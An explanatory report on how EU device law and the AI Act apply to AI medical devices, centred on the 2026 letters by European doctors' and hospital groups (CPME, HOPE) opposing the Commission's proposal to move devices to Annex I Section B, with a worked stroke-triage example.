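# The European doctors' and hospitals' call to keep AI medical devices under the EU AI Act

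## Which EU laws apply to AI in medical devices?

Two sets of EU rules apply to medical devices that use artificial intelligence. The first is product safety law, made up of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. The second is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on AI that sets duties according to risk. On 10 March 2026, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE) asked EU lawmakers in an open letter to keep AI medical devices under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Three months earlier, the European Commission (2025), which drafts EU legislation, had proposed that those rules no longer apply directly to these devices.

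### When software is a medical device

Under the MDR, a medical device is any instrument, apparatus, implant, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings. These purposes include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease, so a program that only estimates a patient's risk of falling ill can qualify. Medicines are excluded because a device may not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. Software can count as a device without hardware of its own, wherever it runs. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

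The same code can therefore be a medical device when one company sells it and an ordinary product when another does. A watch app that analyses heart rhythm falls under the MDR if it is sold as a way to detect atrial fibrillation, but not if it is sold as a fitness tracker. A disclaimer in the small print would not necessarily keep the app outside the MDR, since the intended purpose comes from the label, the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Article 7 of the MDR separately forbids advertising that suggests uses beyond the stated purpose. Member states decide borderline cases, and the Commission can rule for the whole Union.

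### Risk classes, notified bodies and the CE mark

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest, according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The IVDR has its own scale, from class A up to class D. For software under the MDR the decisive provision is Rule 11 of Annex VIII, which in the text of 2017 works as follows:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy falls in class IIa.
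- It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes falls in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software falls in class I.

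On that wording, a program that helps doctors choose treatment for an acute stroke would be in class III, since a wrong decision can kill or disable the patient. Rule 11 doesn't distinguish between software with and without AI, so a hand-written formula and a neural network with the same intended purpose are in the same class. Two other provisions can raise the class of software. A program that drives another device, or influences its use, takes that device's class, and where several rules fit, the strictest one applies. Very little software used in diagnosis or treatment therefore remains in class I.

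A device's class determines who checks it before sale. Every manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a device meets the legal requirements. For most class I devices, the manufacturer does this alone by drawing up the technical documentation and declaring that the product conforms. From class IIa upwards, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess certain products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. To limit this conflict of interest, the MDR bars manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose any earlier refusal. It also requires the body's staff to be free from financial pressure that could influence their judgement.

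The notified body also checks devices in higher classes more closely. It examines the technical documentation of every class III device. For class IIb, except for most implants, it must examine the documentation of at least one representative device per group of similar devices, and for class IIa at least one per category. A company with several class IIa programs in the same category could therefore bring one to market before anyone outside the company had reviewed that program's documentation. In every class, the manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation, a continuing review of the clinical data on safety and performance. Certificates last at most five years. During that time, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, makes unannounced visits, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

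Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the device. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the device meets the applicable rules, and no public authority awards it. A device with the mark can move freely across the EU, and member states may not obstruct its sale, although they may restrict the use of particular devices on grounds that the MDR does not cover.

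### How the AI Act reaches devices

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may or may not adapt after deployment. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For a medical device, that is normally the manufacturer. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its authority, other than for private purposes. In health care, this is often a hospital or a practice. The MDR's term "user" is wider in one respect, because it includes lay people. For example, a patient who checks a mole at home with a diagnostic app is a user under the MDR but not a deployer under the AI Act.

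Most of the AI Act's duties fall on high-risk systems, and devices enter that category through Article 6(1). The text as amended in 2026, which the law firm edition Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, contains two conditions, and an AI system must meet both:

1. The system is itself a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or the provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
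2. That product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under the same law before it goes on the market or into service.

Diagnostic software sold on its own meets the first condition because the software is the device. AI built into a larger product can meet it as a safety component, which is a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. An example would be an AI routine that stops an infusion pump when it detects air in the line. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added that AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers feared that the old definition classed more AI as high-risk than the risks justified.

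The second condition ties the AI Act to the device classes. Representatives of the member states sit on two advisory groups, the Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which together endorsed guidance on how the laws interact, numbered AIB 2025-1 and MDCG 2025-6. The official notice of its release, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), bears the date 19 June 2025. In that guidance MDCG (2025) worked out the result class by class, for devices that are AI systems or contain one as a safety component:

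| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (similar to devices but without a medical purpose) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
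| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation, and the table is not exhaustive. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, but they kept the two basic conditions, and OpenRegulatory's consultancy guide *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) still listed the guidance as current in August 2026.

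Rule 11 often determines whether medical software is high-risk under the AI Act. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, where a notified body must be involved, and that involvement makes the AI high-risk. But as MDCG stressed, a high-risk label under the AI Act does not lift a device into a higher class under the MDR or IVDR. Nor does Article 6(1) create a new duty to go to a notified body; it applies where the device laws already impose one. The result can look odd for a class I measuring device, because the notified body examines only the measuring function, yet according to the table its involvement is enough to make the AI inside high-risk.

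The last row of the table covers hospitals that make their own AI. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution build a device and use it in-house without a notified body. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, and publish a declaration about the device. It must also show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level. It may not pass the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. A hospital that trains its own sepsis warning system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. But Article 6(1), the route by which commercial devices can become high-risk, does not cover in-house devices like this one.

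The AI Act's bans on certain AI practices (Article 5) and its transparency duties (Article 50) apply whatever the device class, including to devices marked "No" in the table. Such a device can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which does not depend on product law.

For systems that are high-risk, Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15) contains what the rest of the debate calls the high-risk requirements:

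- **Article 8:** compliance with the whole set, in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art
- **Article 9:** risk management throughout the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights
- **Article 10:** governance of training, validation and testing data, including checks for bias
- **Article 11:** technical documentation, complete before sale and kept up to date
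- **Article 12:** automatic logging of events
- **Article 13:** transparency and instructions that let deployers interpret and use the output properly
- **Article 14:** design for effective human oversight
- **Article 15:** accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

For AI medical devices, these requirements apply from 2 August 2028. Article 8 lets manufacturers include the AI testing, reporting and documentation in procedures they already run under the device laws, and Article 11 requires a single set of technical documentation covering both the AI Act and the device laws. The AI Act also uses the term "conformity assessment", which it defines as the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements in Section 2.

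Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly only to products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR and IVDR. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and any equivalent requirements have to come through the sector's own legislation.

### How the EU makes and amends these laws

The MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act are all regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without a national law to carry them out. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, can each amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text. Advisory bodies give opinions during the process. Negotiators from the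 three institutions often settle a compromise in private before the formal votes. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* described the Omnibus at this stage, with a compromise agreed but approval by Parliament and Council still to come.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, in November 2025. Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The revision of the device regulations that the Commission proposed in December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, is a separate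 bill that has to go through the same procedure. Both can change how the AI Act treats a medical device.

Some changes can be made without a new law of this kind. A regulation can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement the regulation or amend its non-essential parts, and implementing acts, which set uniform, detailed rules for applying it. For example, the MDR allows the Commission to use an implementing act to decide how the classification rules apply to a given category of devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where AI Act duties may be reduced because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection.

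## What did the doctors and hospitals ask for, and on what grounds?

CPME and HOPE mainly represent the people who use AI medical devices and the institutions that buy them. CPME is a not-for-profit association of 36 national medical associations, which have more than 1.7 million doctors. HOPE, founded in 1966, brings together national associations of public and private hospitals and other owners of health and social care services. CPME and HOPE's *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) lists 37 HOPE member organisations, while HOPE's *Position on the revision of the Medical Devices and In-vitro Diagnostic Regulations* (2026), published four months later, lists 36.

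They addressed the letter of 10 March 2026 to the Members of the European Parliament, the member states' representatives in the Council's working party on telecommunications and the information society, and two European commissioners. The commissioners were Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio includes technology policy, and Michael McGrath, whose portfolio includes justice and consumer protection. They did not address it to Olivér Várhelyi, the health commissioner. The choice of addressees matches the bill then under negotiation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which CPME's *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) names as the occasion for the appeal. The Commission's own proposal to move devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B was in the other bill, the revision of the MDR and IVDR (the "device revision").

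CPME and HOPE asked lawmakers to keep medical devices and in vitro diagnostics within the scope of the AI Act, and to apply the high-risk requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 to them. Devices were already in Section A, so this was a request to leave the law unchanged. The two organisations wrote that the MDR and IVDR ensure general safety and performance but "were not designed for adaptive, data-driven systems". They said the AI Act would add oversight of risks specific to AI "while fully preserving the integrity and primacy of the MDR and IVDR". Both sets of rules would therefore apply, but CPME and HOPE did not explain what primacy would mean in practice if the two conflicted.

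CPME had taken the same position a month before. Its *Feedback to Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), dated 12 February, warned against the move to Section B because important safeguards, such as human oversight under Article 14, would no longer apply to devices. The paper did support fixed later dates for the high-risk rules, including 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, the date that the Omnibus eventually set.

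### The five arguments

The two-page letter contains no figures and no case of a patient harmed by an AI device, so its five arguments rest on legal and clinical reasoning.

**Clarity and consistency.** According to CPME and HOPE, the AI Act sets out what a notified body should look at before it certifies a high-risk AI device. Without the Act, the capacity to certify such devices would depend on "individual implementation choices at the level of notified bodies". Since manufacturers choose their notified body, one company might have to report its software's accuracy separately for men and women, for example, while a competitor using a different body could report a single overall figure. CPME and HOPE expected the common rules to give manufacturers legal certainty about what notified bodies check and how, and to benefit hospitals and other deployers, which have their own duties under the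 AI Act. A uniform EU law would also keep member states from legislating separately.

**Risks that the device rules do not name.** The letter lists risks related to machine learning, bias, performance drift (a model's loss of accuracy over time), unrepresentative data, and the way developers train and validate a model. Any of these can lead to an unsafe clinical decision. For instance, a model trained on patients from one large hospital may do worse in a rural clinic, and its accuracy may fall when a hospital replaces its scanners. In support, CPME and HOPE cited joint guidance in which the Artificial Intelligence Board and the MDCG describe the AI Act as complementing the device regulations on hazards specific to AI. They claim that the MDR and IVDR do not address these risks "explicitly", which leaves open how far those laws' general safety requirements already cover them.

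They also pointed to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers can keep training and tuning these models, and users influence the output through the wording of their prompts. CPME and HOPE contrasted this with the production of a drug or the industrial process behind a device, which they called "deterministic and reproducible". Two doctors who word their prompts differently can get different answers from a product that the manufacturer has not changed. Later that month, in CPME's *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026), its rapporteur on AI, Christian Lovis, distinguished deep learning for image recognition from generative AI such as medical scribes, which draft notes of consultations and may not return the same result twice for the same prompt. He concluded that generative AI needs tailored rules such as human oversight. However,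 a scribe that only takes notes may have no medical purpose under the MDR and so may not be a medical device.

CPME and HOPE argued that the AI Act's high-risk requirements become part of the conformity assessment that a device already undergoes, in reply to critics who fear that manufacturers will face two assessments. They based this on Article 8(2) of the Act and inferred that the same notified bodies would assess medical devices and high-risk AI. They added that the joint guidance already helps manufacturers apply the AI Act and medical device law together.

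**Minimum standards for datasets.** CPME and HOPE said developers should train health care AI on validated data tailored to health care, because unvalidated content can put wrong information into a system that supports clinical decisions. They also wanted manufacturers to be open about the technology and its training data, as the AI Act requires. Under the same heading, they raised machine-to-machine communication, automated retrieval of information, and "agentic" architecture, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own instead of only producing answers. They wrote that the MDR and IVDR do not address these, whereas the EU designed the AI Act with such future risks in mind.

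CPME and HOPE argued that health care will continue to adopt AI slowly if the many AI products on the market lack proper certification. They said the AI Act improves human oversight and transparency, and makes it easier for deployers to understand and explain what a system does. They wanted notified bodies to be able to evaluate the design of human oversight, the quality of the datasets, the method of validating the model, the plan for monitoring its performance, and the automatic logging of events. They noted that logs can matter in liability disputes.

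The argument about trust goes back to CPME's *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), which is listed at the end of the letter. CPME blamed the low uptake of AI partly on the lack of third-party certification for most products on offer, and partly on doctors' doubts about systems built on data of unknown origin. Certification could help with both. But CPME also listed the cost of equipment and specialist staff, the time that new technology takes away from patients, and deployers' new obligations under the AI Act. By CPME's account, the Act could therefore slow uptake as well as encourage it.

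That 2024 paper also helps explain why doctors care about logs and human oversight. In it, CPME said that a doctor cannot be liable for the machine's failure, and that responsibility for errors arising from the use of AI should lie with the health care organisation that adopts the system, possibly with the developer. HOPE represents many such organisations. The joint letter mentions liability only as a reason for logging and leaves open who should be responsible for mistakes.

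### CPME's amendments to the two bills

On 25 March, CPME announced that its General Assembly had adopted proposed amendments to both the device revision and the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its president, Ole Johan Bakke, warned that the accelerated Omnibus procedure threatened to become "reckless and undemocratic deregulation" without proper scrutiny from ethicists and health professionals. CPME had already complained about the pace in *Calling for credibility of digital regulations in Europe* (2026), published on 12 February. Amendments to Parliament's draft report were due that day, one week after Parliament had published it.

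CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) made the letter's general request specific. It would delete Article 4 of the bill, which makes the move to Section B, and the passages of recital 23 that justify the move. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. In this one, the Commission argued that applying the AI Act and the device regulations in parallel could create overlaps and stifle innovation. CPME answered that, after the move, essential safeguards would not apply, including human oversight and risk management aimed at bias, performance drift and the training of deployers. It preferred further guidance to a change in the law and stressed that legislation should be stable. It welcomed one part of the recital, which would require notified bodies that assess high-risk AI to meet the requirements in Article 31 of the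 AI Act.

In the same document, CPME also asked to relax the rules for standalone software updates that "do not materially change the risk to patients", including updates to decision-support systems, by exempting them from reassessment by a notified body. CPME argued that the MDR's scrutiny of such updates was disproportionate because a medical professional remains ultimately responsible for the decision. This request is in tension with the letter's concern about systems that change after certification. Much would depend on who decides that an update leaves the risk unchanged, which CPME's wording does not specify.

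CPME added this exemption to the Commission's new version of Rule 11 on software classes and left the rest of that version almost unchanged. The new version puts software with a clinical benefit in class I by default, then lists the situations that require a higher class. Software placed in class I under this rule would normally fall outside the high-risk category of Article 6(1), even if devices stayed in Section A. CPME's amendments do not address this second way for software to avoid the high-risk requirements.

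CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the call to keep devices in Section A, but none of its twelve numbered amendments concerns Annex I, because the Commission had not proposed to move devices in that bill. Its proposals include:

- restoring the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, which the Commission wanted to replace with encouragement by public authorities
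- making certain providers and deployers appoint an AI officer to monitor compliance, on the model of the data protection officer
- obliging the Commission to adopt common specifications (technical rules that can stand in for missing industry standards) by 2 December 2027, where the legal conditions for them exist
- adding "autonomous actions and operations" to the definition of an AI system.

The last of these complicates the letter's fourth argument. On 10 March, CPME and HOPE described the AI Act as the law made for agentic systems. Eleven days later, CPME adopted the view of the rapporteur of Parliament's legal affairs committee that the Act's definition does not cover AI agents, because it mentions outputs but not actions. The definition introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so it arguably covers agents already. But if the rapporteur was right, keeping devices under the AI Act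 would not by itself bring medical AI agents under the high-risk requirements.

### The joint letters of April and July 2026

By early April the Omnibus had become a more direct threat to the doctors' position. Parliament's proposals for the bill would have removed Section A altogether, affecting machinery, toys and other products as well as medical devices. CPME and HOPE therefore joined a much wider group. Thirty-two organisations and two individuals signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 April, just before the three EU institutions began to negotiate a common text. The signatories included consumer and digital rights groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Disability Forum. TÜV-Verband and the TIC Council also signed; they represent testing and certification companies and so have a commercial interest in independent checks.

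The coalition's first example of the harm it expected was medical devices, relying on the letter of 10 March. Its second was AI used as a safety component in toys. In a new argument about simplification, the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* said that if lawmakers gave up Section A, they would have to amend around twelve separate laws to bring AI requirements back sector by sector. Companies and authorities would then face diverging rules instead of one common set.

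The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, and the dispute moved to the device revision. On 15 July CPME and HOPE wrote again, this time with BEUC, the European consumer organisation; ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting; CDT Europe, a digital rights group; and the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists (EAHP). Várhelyi, the health commissioner, was now among the addressees, as he had been in April. CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026) contains three demands:

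1. Keep the MDR and IVDR in Section A by deleting Article 4 and recital 23 of the device revision, together with Article 1, point (5)(b), and Article 2, point (5)(b), which amend the MDR and the IVDR.
2. Ensure effective coordination within the Commission, notably between its health department (DG SANTE) and the AI Office, which helps to oversee the AI Act.
3. Use guidance to make the two frameworks work together, and leave the protections in place.

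The six organisations repeated much of their reasoning from March, but gave far more detail on why they saw no duplication. Besides the single set of technical documentation, they pointed to the single EU declaration of conformity. A manufacturer can combine the quality management and monitoring duties of both laws, and the reporting of serious incidents is linked to the existing system for devices. A notified body for devices can also assess conformity with the AI Act once it has shown competence in AI. The Omnibus had since made this easier, because a body now needs only one application and one assessment to cover several areas.

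In the July letter, the six organisations also objected to the Commission's alternative, which was to write AI requirements for devices into implementing or delegated acts where needed. According to the CPME text, some of the AI Act's protections, such as the duties of deployers and the protection of fundamental rights, have no basis in the device regulations, and others "would inevitably be watered down". The organisations gave no example of a protection that would be watered down. They also objected to the timing, because lawmakers had debated the matter at length in the Omnibus and settled it only months before. The letter still mentions public trust but does not repeat the earlier claim that the AI Act would speed up adoption.

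HOPE set out its own view of the device revision in the same month. It welcomed the general aim of simplification, but it too wanted recital 23 and Article 4 removed. It also asked for significant changes to reduce the burden of formal requirements on devices that hospitals make for their own use. Article 6(1) of the AI Act does not cover these devices, so HOPE was defending strict rules for the AI that hospitals buy while seeking lighter rules for the devices they make themselves.

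In a position paper of 9 July, the German Medical Association (2026) was more flexible about which law should contain the safeguards. It asked lawmakers either to drop the move to Section B or to write all the high-risk requirements into the MDR, together with the deployer duties in Article 26 of the AI Act. Under the Commission's bill, the Commission would only have to "take into account" the high-risk requirements when it adopts detailed rules for AI devices. The association wanted this changed to "include", with an explicit reference to human oversight and deployers. It also insisted that devices should not leave Section A before the replacement rules take effect, since patients would have less protection in the meantime. Neither CPME's amendments nor the July letter contains a fallback of this kind.

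### Have CPME and HOPE changed their position?

A health sector statement issued while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act seems to conflict with the call to keep AI medical devices under the Act, although it did not ask for them to be left out. The *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), dated 14 June 2023, stresses that AI medical devices "are already regulated" under the MDR and IVDR. Its signatories feared conflicting requirements and "two-track systems", with one procedure for the AI in a device and another for the rest. They backed Parliament's idea of treating AI Act obligations as fulfilled where sectoral law already addressed them.

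Neither CPME nor HOPE signed the statement. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) published the names of all eleven signatories, which include the manufacturers' associations COCIR and MedTech Europe, the patient group Lung Cancer Europe, and bodies representing urologists, nurses and health managers. The statement is therefore evidence of disagreement within health care rather than of a reversal by the groups that wrote the 2026 letter.

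CPME's position has been steady since the Commission first proposed the AI Act. Its *Feedback on Commission Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed high-risk status for AI medical devices that need a third-party assessment, and called this necessary for patient safety. It also supported checking the AI requirements within the existing device procedure, to spare providers an extra burden. CPME repeated both points in the 2026 letter. Its position on audits has changed more. In 2021 it wanted independent external auditors to examine how providers develop their systems, whereas under its 2026 amendments the provider or deployer would appoint the AI officer.

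HOPE's emphasis has shifted more. HOPE's *Position Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called for a specific regulatory approach to health care "in addition to a strong horizontal cross-sector regulation of AI", and for the EU to implement the MDR and IVDR in a way that included AI. In a later interview, given while the AI Act was still a proposal and reported in Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Championing a health sector-specific approach to AI*, HOPE's chief executive Pascal Garel advocated "a health sector-specific approach to AI" and found the planned combination of the AI Act and the rules on health data "rather confusing". He worried that general rules would miss dangers specific to health care, such as harm from systems that seem low-risk. In 2026 HOPE defended the AI Act, which Garel had criticised, but none of these documents contains a request to exempt medical devices from it.

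Medical organisations remain divided. In October 2026, ESTRO, the European society for radiotherapy and oncology, joined five industry associations in asking Parliament and the Council for a single regulatory route for AI medical devices, as Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026) reported. Two of the five, COCIR and MedTech Europe, had also signed the 2023 statement.

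## What would change if devices moved from Section A to Section B?

Article 4 of the device revision, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would delete points 11 and 12 of Section A, which name the MDR and the IVDR, and add both regulations to Section B as points 21 and 22. Lawmakers would have to renumber these new points because the Omnibus has since used number 21 for machinery. After the move, only the few articles listed in Article 2(2) of the AI Act would apply to high-risk AI in these devices.

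A notified body might accept class IIb for a program that flags head CT scans showing a possible stroke and moves them to the top of the radiologist's reading list. Its reason would be that a radiologist reads every scan anyway, so a mistake by the program would cause delay but not decide the treatment. A stricter body might insist on class III, but the program is high-risk under Article 6(1) in either class.

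Suppose also that the company first sells the program in autumn 2028, after the high-risk requirements start to apply to devices on 2 August. Under a generous transition that the European Union kept in the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before that date can go on selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. For much of the AI that hospitals already use, the choice between the two sections may therefore make no difference for years.

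### What Article 2(2) leaves in force

In the version that the European Union adopted in July 2026, Article 2(2) keeps these provisions for high-risk AI in Section B products:

| Provision | Subject | Effect on a device in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classification as high-risk | The device keeps the label |
| Article 60a | Testing in real-world conditions | Member states may allow it under frameworks they adopt themselves |
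| Articles 102 to 110 | Amendments to other EU laws, for example on aircraft and cars | No AI requirements for devices |
| Articles 111 and 112 | Transition periods and reviews of the Act | No design or safety duties |
| Articles 57 to 59 | Regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for developing and testing AI) | Only once device law has integrated the high-risk requirements |

The first row shows how a device can be high-risk without having to meet the high-risk requirements. Article 6(1) refers to all the product laws in Annex I, so the stroke program would meet its two conditions in either section. But the duties that normally follow from the label are in other articles, which Article 2(2) leaves out for Section B devices. In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, published in March 2026, the legal scholars Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu objected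 to this result. They were writing about Parliament's amendments to the Omnibus, which relied on the same switch.

The following would no longer apply to the stroke program:

- the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15
- the provider's duties in Articles 16 to 25, such as running a quality management system for AI, keeping logs, correcting faulty systems, and having written agreements with suppliers of AI components
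- the hospital's duties as deployer in Article 26
- the AI part of the conformity assessment (Article 43)
- monitoring after sale and incident reporting under Articles 72 and 73
- fines under Article 99, which for providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover
- the power of equality bodies and similar authorities to obtain the AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority (Article 77).

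The MDR has its own rules on several of these subjects, including quality management, monitoring and incidents, and those would continue to apply.

Article 2(2) excludes more of the AI Act than its supporters usually mention. Under it, "only" the listed articles apply. Read literally, this also excludes the duty to support AI literacy (Article 4), the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. All three would still apply to a class I program that is not high-risk, because Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems. The riskier device would then be subject to fewer duties under the AI Act than the less risky one. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted this, and a court might read the provision more narrowly.

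Manufacturers would also lose the AI Act's permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus gave providers of high-risk systems this permission in Article 4a, which is not on the list. A company that wanted to check whether its program misses more strokes in one ethnic group would have to find another legal ground in data protection law.

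If an authority regarded the stroke program as an emergency patient triage system, the company could not safely assume that the move to Section B had freed it from the high-risk requirements. Article 2(2) covers systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), but emergency patient triage is separately high-risk under Annex III. A program that decides whose scan a doctor reads first comes close to triage. In the Omnibus, the European Union settled which conformity assessment applies when a Section A product also falls under Annex III, but it adopted no equivalent rule for Section B. The rest of the example assumes that the program falls outside Annex III, because it sorts images for reading and does not rank patients for treatment.

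### What the Commission would put in their place

The European Commission justified the move in recital 23 by the risk of overlaps, but it did not name any overlapping requirement. It also decided against an impact assessment for the bill, saying there were "no viable alternatives" to its simplification measures. That is hard to accept for the AI Act at least, since the Commission had proposed an alternative, the Omnibus, a month earlier.

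The Commission asked for evidence in September and October 2025 and received 427 valid submissions, including 199 from companies, 61 from business associations and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission reported support for making the device rules more consistent with EU legislation on AI, but this does not necessarily mean that respondents supported taking devices out of the high-risk regime.

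In place of the AI Act's requirements, the bill gives the Commission powers to write new ones. Article 1(5)(b) adds two paragraphs to Article 5 of the MDR, and Article 2(5)(b) is the counterpart for the IVDR. Under the MDR, the Commission could use three instruments:

1. Implementing acts under the existing Article 5(6), which settle how to apply the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR.
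2. Delegated acts under a new Article 5(7), which could change those requirements or add new ones for "emerging risks or technologies".
3. Common specifications under Article 9.

Under a new Article 5(8), the Commission "shall take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it uses any of these instruments for high-risk AI devices. This is the only obligation, so the Commission may decide never to use the instruments for AI, and the bill sets no deadline. If it does use them, it must consider requirements such as human oversight and data governance, but it could give reasons for leaving either out.

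The Omnibus shows what a firmer commitment looks like. It moved machinery to Section B, with conditions that the European Commission did not include in its earlier proposal for devices:

| | Machinery (adopted in 2026) | Medical devices (proposed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission adopt AI requirements? | Yes | No |
| Which AI Act provisions must it consider? | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Articles 8 to 15 |
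| What must it do with them? | Ensure that the new rules reflect the relevant requirements, with a consistent level of protection | Take them into account |
| By when? | The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | No deadline |
| Are deployer duties included? | No | No |

The European Union said the deadline for machinery was meant "to avoid a legal gap", but the device bill has no protection against such a gap. In the Commission's defence, EU law already uses the wording "take into account" for AI in aircraft, and under a recital of the Omnibus, Section B laws are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". But a recital cannot oblige the Commission to act by a certain date. The Commission could also have written AI requirements directly into the safety requirements of Annex I, as the device revision does for cybersecurity.

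Lawyers and certifiers disagree about how many of the AI Act's requirements would return. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* predicts that significant parts of them will return through Annex I and common specifications. Sebastian Fischer of the certification company TÜV SÜD also expected the requirements in effect to move into Annex I, according to a report on the bill by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte were more cautious because the Commission had not proposed any acts to bring the requirements back. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, likewise treats the requirements as inapplicable unless an act explicitly brings specific ones back.

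The bill's wording supports the cautious reading. It empowers the Commission to update Annex I but does not require it to, although Hogan Lovells described the Commission as "tasked" with doing so. The prediction may still prove right, because doctors, and perhaps notified bodies that want common criteria, would press the Commission to act. But a hospital that buys the stroke program in 2028 could not rely on a political forecast.

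Delay could also hurt manufacturers. Palmieri and Nolte warned that the Commission might reintroduce requirements abruptly and force companies into costly redesigns. If the stroke program went on sale in 2028 without automatic logging, and a delegated act required logging two years later, the company might have to rebuild and recertify a product that hospitals were already using.

Devices kept in Section A could still get relief from duplicate duties, because the delegated acts due by August 2027 under Article 2(13) can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. Each duty applies until the Commission has found an equivalent in device law, and the overall level of protection may not fall. Moving devices to Section B would mean that no duty applied until the Commission had written one. Article 2(13) does not cover Article 26, so the Commission could not use it to relieve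 hospitals.

### The stroke program at certification

If devices stay in Section A, the company applies to one notified body, which checks the program against the MDR and the high-risk requirements in a single procedure. The body would check where the training scans came from, whether they represent the patients and scanners the program is meant for, and how a radiologist can recognise and overrule a wrong result. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which refers to Annex VII, the body can demand full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary and, as a last resort, to the trained model itself. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the program before it applies again.

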